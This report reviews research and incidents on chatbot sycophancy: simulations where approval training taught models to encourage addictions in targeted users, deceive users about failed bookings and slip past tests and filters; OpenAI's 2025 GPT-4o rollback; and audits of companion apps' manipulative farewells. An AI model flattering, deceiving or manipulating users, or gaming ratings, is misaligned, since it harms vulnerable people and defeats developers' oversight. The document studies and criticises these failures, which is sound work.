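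Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 76,800 opening situations for therapy-talk, each with notes on the patient's history and character and a message to the chatbot. The model in training wrote one reply, and a separate copy of Llama-3-8B rated it from 1 to 10 as the patient might. In each round, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. This method learns from single ratings and does not need two replies to the same message, so it suits the feedback that apps collect. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

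When every patient rewarded encouragement, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became steadily more extreme. The chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences of a habit and began to encourage it. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model praises her plan and advises her on how to avoid getting caught. In the booking setting, users could not see when the software had failed, and the model learned to tell them that failed bookings had gone through.

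### When 2 per cent of users reward bad advice

Many patients would presumably rather hear a hard truth than approval of a habit they want to break. Williams and colleagues therefore ran therapy-talk again with two kinds of patient. "Gameable" patients, whom the notes described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it endorsed the habit. The rest, described as independent, gave high ratings when it discouraged the habit. Even when only 2 per cent of patients were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage the habit in them, while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of the others.

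Changing a few words in a patient's notes could reverse the chatbot's advice. In a version where 10 per cent of patients are gameable, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take a little to get through his shifts. If his notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it tells him to take the drug. If they describe him as willing to look at what his addiction has done to his family, it suggests exercise or meditation and offers to help him plan the week.

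Such a small group matters because training raises the average rating over all users, but the chatbot can write a different reply for each one. Suppose, using invented ratings, that gameable patients rate encouragement 8 and caution 3, while other patients rate encouragement 2 and caution 7. If 2 per cent of patients are gameable, a chatbot that cautions everybody averages 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 3 = 6.92, and one that encourages everybody averages 2.12. Encouraging the gameable patients and cautioning the rest averages 7.02, the highest average possible. The gain would be smaller with a smaller gameable group, but splitting the replies would still score best as long as the chatbot could tell the patients apart.

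The developer would see this change as a rise of 0.1 in average satisfaction. Every gameable patient would now be getting harmful advice, but these patients account for only 2 in 100 conversations, so someone who read 30 random conversations would more often than not see none of theirs. Serious harm to a few users can therefore go unnoticed in an average over all users, or even raise it.

The 2 per cent is a setting in the simulation, not an estimate of how many real people would reward bad advice. In a blog post about the paper, the researchers argue that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share. They point out that a language model can talk about Paris even if Paris doesn't make up 5 per cent of its training data. If they are right, large apps are more exposed than small ones, because even 0.1 per cent of ten million conversations is 10,000 examples to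 learn from.

The model could also single out gameable patients without a note that they were gullible. In a test with equal numbers of gameable and other patients, the notes differed only in that gameable patients liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another test, the model started with identical information about both groups and could distinguish them only from the conversation. It gave harmful advice in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable patients and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. A chatbot that recognises such users poorly will therefore also harm people who never rewarded bad advice.

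### Why tests and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to like it. Even when every patient had been gameable, training often made no difference to the scores. When 2 per cent had been gameable, the scores matched the original model's. The test questions contained none of the cues that set off the harmful advice. In the comments on their post, the researchers guess that adding those cues would expose much more of the harmful behaviour, but a developer would first have to know which cues to add.

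The researchers also mixed examples of safe and unsafe replies into the training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, harm in therapy-talk fell only slightly. Scores on the standard tests improved, however, so a developer who relied on them might have thought the problem was solved.

Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini judged the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before training. In therapy-talk it caught most of the bad advice, but the model still learned to give it. Among the conversations that passed, slightly permissive replies still earned higher ratings than firm ones, and the model became more permissive than any example it had seen. For instance, a judge would pass both a reply that comforts the man who drinks every night and one that mentions his drinking. If patients always rate the comforting reply higher, the filtered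 data still push the chatbot away from mentioning the drinking. In the simulation, this kind of pressure eventually led the model to encourage harmful behavior outright.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model began talking users out of their plans. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one manipulative habit leaves the model with an incentive to develop a subtler one. The judge was more useful for checking finished replies, and in therapy-talk it could have blocked most of the harmful ones before a patient saw them. It would be less useful against soothing, which is seldom apparent from a single reply.

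Reading the model's reasoning was no safeguard either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasons before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the patient. In one test, the patient's notes said thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him, and only one of 20 replies advised him against taking it.

### How far the simulated users matter

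The simulated patients rewarded bad advice because they were instructed to. In the overspending scenario, for example, the rating model's prompt included the statement that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore cannot show that real patients rate this way. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough to cause the problem, and that such a minority is plausible. People like to have their views confirmed, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and they cannot always see what a chatbot has done. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that, if some users reward harmful advice and the chatbot can recognise them, training on approval can teach it to give them that advice. The simulation cannot show how many such users a real app has.

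Llama-3-8B was also a small model and is now an old one. The researchers found the same rise in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, but even that has only 27 billion parameters and is small compared with today's leading assistants. A more capable model might keep its safety training better, or it might be better at working out which users will reward which behaviour. Meta's live training on hearts made a larger model only slightly less safe, but Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety, whereas Williams and colleagues rewarded only approval. Harm confined to 2 per cent of users might also not have shown up in Meta's published averages.

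Williams and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the experiment with real patients would be costly and ethically doubtful. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human evaluators' judgements led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study is useful evidence that real people can be fooled into approving a bad answer, though the stakes were much lower. The simulation also provides little evidence about long relationships with a companion, because therapy-talk lasts for a single reply. The researchers tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training became unstable and did not make the chatbot noticeably more harmful.

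*PRISM-X* (2026), which compares simulated users with real ones, gives further reason for caution. It found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots. The simulated users also kept seeking a relationship at the same high level however the chatbot responded. The paper warns that simulated conversations may become less like human ones as they go on. A single-reply setting such as therapy-talk avoids that drift, but an overly agreeable simulated user could still be too easy to please.

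*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) removes the instruction to reward bad advice. Its simulated users, played by the newer model Qwen3 8B, either praised general qualities such as clarity or expressed harmless preferences about style, and they accepted refusals without complaint. The paper still concludes that a model can gradually become misaligned when developers repeatedly update it on such feedback. Because these users never asked for anything harmful, the result suggests that repeated updating is itself a risk, and it is not a replication of the 2 per cent finding.

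A simulation's results can also be built into its rules. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) had 20 simulated students consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to answer in one of six styles but not trained further. In all ten simulated classrooms, an affirming style left students less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than having no chatbot at all. But the rules raised a student's self-reliance whenever the student dealt with a worry without the chatbot, which put any chatbot that attracted students at a disadvantage. Tamai and Dan describe this mechanism and note that their figures do not measure effects on people.

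### The cost of a warmer tone

Sycophancy can also arise without anyone rewarding it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to sound warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using any user feedback.

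The researchers asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question.

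| Question put to the models | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tasks ranged from 4.9 to 8.6. Even the smaller increases matter for a product people turn to when unhappy, because sadness widened the gap by more than half. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might treat it as an interesting possibility.

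Further training of any kind can damage a model, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models kept most of their general ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

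Together with Meta's results, this suggests that training on user signals could lead indirectly to sycophancy. Training on hearts made Meta's assistant more cheerful, and the Oxford experiment indicates that a warmer style can make a model agree more with false beliefs. Nobody has shown both steps in one system, and the rewritten replies may have differed from the originals in more than warmth. Most of the questions also had a correct answer, unlike a question about whether to leave a marriage. The researchers report early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily in personal advice, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

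### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

Warm models are most likely to make mistakes when the user is already mistaken, and in a long conversation one mistake can lead to another. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of people who became confident in outlandish beliefs after extended chats. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether this requires faulty reasoning by the user. The user in their model updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

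The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of the two, chosen at random in proportion to her current confidence in each. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth. With probability π it replies sycophantically, presenting whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make that evidence up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim.

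If a user believes the chatbot is impartial, each piece of evidence shifts her odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To go from even odds to 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood, or odds of 99 to 1, she needs to hear 12 more pieces for it than against it, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. This happens in less than 1 per cent of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of those with one that is always sycophantic, because the chatbot gives evidence for whichever opinion she leans towards first.

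Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. In one, the chatbot reported only true evidence. In the other, the user suspected sycophancy and tried to estimate its extent. Each remedy made false certainty rarer, but a sycophantic chatbot still produced it more often than an impartial one.

| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User suspects sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent evidence | Raised at every π from 0.1 | Raised at π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
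| Chatbot reports only true evidence | Raised at every π from 0.1 | Raised at every π from 0.2 |

A truthful chatbot can still mislead a user by choosing which evidence to share. When the user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40 per cent of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the claim, which is 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). With these numbers, once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, a chatbot that always selects evidence this way will strengthen her belief on average, without stating anything untrue. A suspicious user will also find selective evidence harder to notice than invented evidence, which she can detect when it is frequent.

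The danger to the suspicious user is real but small. If she understands her source correctly and starts from even odds, probability theory implies that she can reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The researchers accept that the increases in risk can be slight, but reply that even a slight increase would affect many people among a billion users.

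They also treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot, which is less convincing. The user in the first column reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, and a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would be safer. The user in the model also can't consult a friend, doctor or newspaper between rounds. Real conversations differ on both counts. The model also takes the chatbot's sycophancy as given, whether it came from user ratings, a warm style or something else.

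## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and OpenAI's changes after it

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then named users' ratings as one probable cause, the clearest admission of this kind from any developer. Most of what is public comes from OpenAI's explanation of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

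### How the update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updates a model by training it further with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, engineers built many versions, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on a small share of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

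Launching whichever of several versions users like most resembles best-of-N selection, applied to whole models instead of single replies. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had added thumbs ratings to the training too, so the tests rewarded much the same thing as the training and were a weak check on it.

OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off, saying it prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some found the model's behaviour slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the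 discussion never reached the formal review, but the employees' account makes the launch look less like an oversight.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models already forbade it. Fortune quotes the rule that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI released the update because it scored well and test users liked it, despite the unease of a few specialists.

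The release of HH began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints started right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every chat, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The test users had liked the model that the public mocked. This may be because the loudest complaints came from unusually attentive users, or because people enjoy compliments until they compare conversations online and find that everyone gets similar praise. An A/B test can't detect the second effect because each participant sees only their own conversations.

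### What it said to people in distress

Much of the mockery concerned silly business plans. When a user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged the more serious problem that the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", which it linked to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance.

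Users' reports fit that description. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites one in which a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said that after an hour the model was insisting they were a divine messenger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to Bloomberg a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for and received affirmations celebrating hunger.

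These are a few striking conversations, at least one of them staged, and OpenAI has not published how often the model replied this way. They do show that the fault was different from soothing users. HH could make an angry man angrier, and he might still have given it a thumbs-up for taking his side.

### How much of it was the thumbs

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

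An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. A man is furious with his sister and wants to send her a bitter message tonight. Of two possible replies, one sympathises and suggests waiting until morning, and the other says he is right and should send it. Each reply's total score is a weighted average of a primary score and an approval score.

| Reply | Primary score | Approval score | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
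|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until morning | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Send it now | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Suppose that two separate changes each move 20 per cent of the weight from the primary score to approval. With either change alone, the advice to wait still scores higher, and a test of that change finds no problem. Together, they push approval past a third of the weight, the point at which training starts to favour the angry message. OpenAI did not publish its weights or say what its primary signal rewards, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the earlier versions were to such a threshold.

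Other statements about the cause vary in confidence. OpenAI's first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something OpenAI routinely used to teach its models, whereas the May account calls the thumbs signal an addition. According to the Times, the teams that examined HH identified a single cause, which was that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This explanation is firmer than any OpenAI put in writing.

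There is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change, because complaints began within hours of the release and OpenAI confirmed the fault. The evidence about the thumbs ratings is weaker, because no published test compares the same update with and without them. Meta did make such a comparison, but with a different model and with hearts instead of thumbs. OpenAI could have settled the question by retraining HH without the thumbs ratings and counting how often each version endorsed a bad idea. If it did, it has not released the result.

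### The version OpenAI restored

The rollback replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on X that other recent updates had also made ChatGPT annoying and "too sycophant-y", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Altman and other executives had been receiving odd emails since March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

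If the thumbs signal was new in HH, it can't explain the flattery in GG, though user approval may still have played a part through another signal. In a passage quoted by the blogger ziyunli, the December 2025 Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two replies. ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day, and staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices did not do appreciably better on internal tests of science or reasoning, so the training seems to have made GPT-4o more likeable without making it much more capable.

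The product's deliberate warmth is another possible cause. Over several years, the Model Behavior team had helped change ChatGPT's voice from a cautious robot's to an empathetic friend's. In the Oxford experiment, training for warmth alone, without ratings, made models agree more often with false beliefs. The public record doesn't show how much each cause contributed to GG.

Hundreds of millions of people then used GG through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Several families have sued. ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a recruiter that he had found a formula that would break the internet.

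Fifty cases among so many users cannot show that the chatbot raised the number of breakdowns, because some people in any population that large will become psychotic in a given month. The transcripts are better evidence of what the model contributed to individual conversations. They show it supplying and defending delusional ideas, not just failing to notice them.

### GPT-5 and the changes of October 2025

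OpenAI promised in May to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. Its first announcement had addressed the ratings by promising to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That should discourage praise that people quickly tire of, but it doesn't correct for dependence. Microsoft's averaging of XiaoIce's session lengths didn't correct for it either.

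In August, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition rather than a generic referral to a hotline. It still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found an improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots less well.

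Another update on 3 October addressed signs of psychosis or mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance, which OpenAI describes as attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies and advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three kinds of before-and-after comparison, each based on replies that fell short of the company's guidelines or that clinicians considered undesirable.

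| Fall in unsatisfactory replies | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test on hard cases, against August's GPT-5 | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimate for live traffic, against August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings of hard cases, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The first row follows from the published scores. For example, the share of acceptable replies in the emotional reliance test rose from 50 to 97 per cent, so unacceptable ones fell from 50 to 3 per cent. Part of that rise comes from how the company built the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company chose cases its existing models were handling badly. A model will score low on a test made of its own failures, and almost any changed model will score higher.

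The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every column, even though they compared against GPT-4o, the older and supposedly worse model. They judged a different set of replies, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to discount the automated scores. Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, while guessing would produce agreement about half the time if good and bad replies were equally common. Even the smallest improvement, a 39 per cent fall across 677 replies, is substantial.

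OpenAI's sample reply about emotional reliance shows how hard it is to define good behaviour in such conversations. A user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model thanks them, says it wants to add to what other people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question might uncover loneliness or a bad experience with friends, which a soothing chatbot would miss. But it also invites another message, so a system tuned to keep users chatting would favour it too.

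### How many users show signs of trouble

In the October post, OpenAI also estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and, as already mentioned, 0.15 per cent show potentially heightened attachment. With 800 million weekly users, the first two shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group.

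OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such numbers a great deal. If 0.05 per cent of users had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the software detected 80 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 0.03 per cent of everyone else, it would flag the published 0.07 per cent of users (0.04 per cent correctly and 0.03 per cent wrongly). More than four in ten of those flagged would not have the symptoms, and the software would miss a fifth of the users who did.

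The estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People with psychosis use popular products too, and OpenAI gave no comparable rate for people who don't use chatbots. It also didn't publish an earlier estimate. According to the Times, the sample dates from after GPT-5's release, so it can't show whether the more flattering versions from the spring had raised the numbers. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress in the spring.

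Altman wrote that serious problems affected "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI counted people who showed signs in a particular week, while the professionals were describing people whom constant validation might harm. Five per cent of 800 million is 40 million people, though most of them will never have a crisis.

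### Protests at a colder model

Many users did not want GPT-5, the safer model. OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o as soon as it released GPT-5, and the newsletter Platformer reported a large backlash. People complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of devoted users begged Altman to keep it. One wrote that any model can say it loves you, but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

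Distress at a chatbot's absence is part of the definition of emotional dependence, so the protests suggest that some users were dependent. They are poor evidence of how many, because people also protest when a company changes a word processor they like, and users who switched to GPT-5 without complaint didn't post about it. Some of the protesters may have lost something that was helping them.

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT users on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. Others said that GPT-5 still agreed with everything. One user with health anxiety complained that it supplied figures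 about illness without question and then offered more, which kept the worry going.

The study depends on what people noticed and remembered, which is not always reliable. One commenter recalled GPT-4o's April release as objective and dated the flattery to versions after May, nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account. The researchers selected posts that mentioned sycophancy, so their data can't be used to estimate how common it was. The study does show that a less agreeable chatbot has drawbacks for some of the people the change is meant to protect.

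OpenAI responded by letting users choose the chatbot's personality. By mid-October 2025, they could pick options such as "candid" or "friendly", and Altman was saying that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". While developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI took account of the preference for GPT-4o's warmth and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings respect adults' wishes and may spare people who dislike flattery. But lonely users who most want agreement can now ask directly for a friendlier chatbot, even if no reward model has learned that preference.

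### Return visits as a sign of usefulness

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness for much of what people do with a general assistant, since a programmer whose code keeps failing, for example, will try a competitor.

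According to OpenAI's own records, HH brought more people back each day than the other versions in the test, but the company withdrew it days later as a risk to users. The higher return rate therefore did not mean that HH was better for people overall, unless OpenAI was wrong to withdraw it. Some of the extra visits may have come from real gains, since Altman announced the update as an improvement in intelligence as well as personality. OpenAI has not published the size of the difference or tried to work out how much of it came from such gains.

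The reception of GPT-5 raises a similar doubt. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff over competitive pressure. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the message. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Here too, the more validating model seems to have been better at keeping users. This is weaker evidence than the HH comparison, because rivals were improving at the same time and nobody had randomly assigned people to the old or new model.

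The pressure continued in December, when Altman declared a "code red" and, as Schechner and colleagues report, told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT. The intended improvements included speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. None of these requires flattery, but the memo also referred to user signals like those used to train GPT-4o, according to a passage quoted by ziyunli.

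Some people at OpenAI had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020 Replika was running on the company's technology. When it began to charge for erotic messages, some distraught users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

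Safety measures do not always reduce user approval, however. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", part of its work on helping ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, it found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. A developer could therefore adopt such a feature without losing popularity, but would have to base that decision on something other than user ratings.

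### Emotional reliance in the 2026 models

OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance before each major release. In the newer tests, simulated users try to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation, which addresses the weakness the Stanford psychiatrists had noticed. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with company policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives results for five successive models.

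| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 75.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 99.1% | 85.6% |

Progress has not been steady. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the share of messages that broke the emotional reliance policy rose from 1.5 to 8.5 per cent, and mental health failures rose twelvefold. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, recovered on mental health but still did worse than GPT-5.4 on emotional reliance, and its self-harm score was the lowest of the five models. OpenAI released all of these models, though it may have seen different figures when it launched GPT-5.5, since the July card reports scores for recent versions of the older models. The company doesn't publish the score that would block a launch.

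A per-message score also understates how likely a user is to see a failure in a long chat. If 95.3 per cent of messages comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 62 per cent chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.953²⁰). Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.02 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its mental health rules, down from 0.03 per cent with GPT-5.5.

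GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulated tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's policy is now that its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users under 18, it also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for relationships with real people. Astra also did better than Sol on emotional reliance among teenagers.

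A month later, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas, though it had praised GPT-5 a year earlier (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This assessment and OpenAI's can both be right, because OpenAI compared Astra with an older model, and a model can improve on its predecessor without being safe enough for teenagers.

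Opinions about flattery are just as divided. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT's flattery as bad as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, said OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

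## Audits of what deployed chatbots say to users in need

To find out whether a chatbot flatters users or tries to keep them talking, auditors send it prepared messages or collect its past conversations, then count how often it gives a particular kind of reply. These counts are more reliable than users' impressions. Auditors don't need the company's training records, so they can compare rival products, but without those records they can seldom tell why a chatbot replied as it did.

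### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 12 per cent of conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing chatbot, and in 23 per cent of those with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008. In long conversations the share could exceed half. When a user says goodbye, the company can tell that they are about to leave, and the chatbot still has one reply in which to change their mind.

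The researchers tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. On each app they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. No real user was trying to leave, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Two authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

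| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Mentions a new selfie and offers to show it | 16% |
| Physical restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
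| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares for each tactic add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies combined tactics. Manipulative replies made up 59 per cent of the total on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 per cent.

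The most common tactic, asking something like "You're leaving already?", is also among the mildest. A friend might well ask the same thing without manipulating anyone, so a coder with a stricter definition of manipulation would report lower rates. Chatbots that say they need the user or pretend to hold them back are harder to defend, and those two tactics account for about a third of the manipulative replies.

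### Why people stayed

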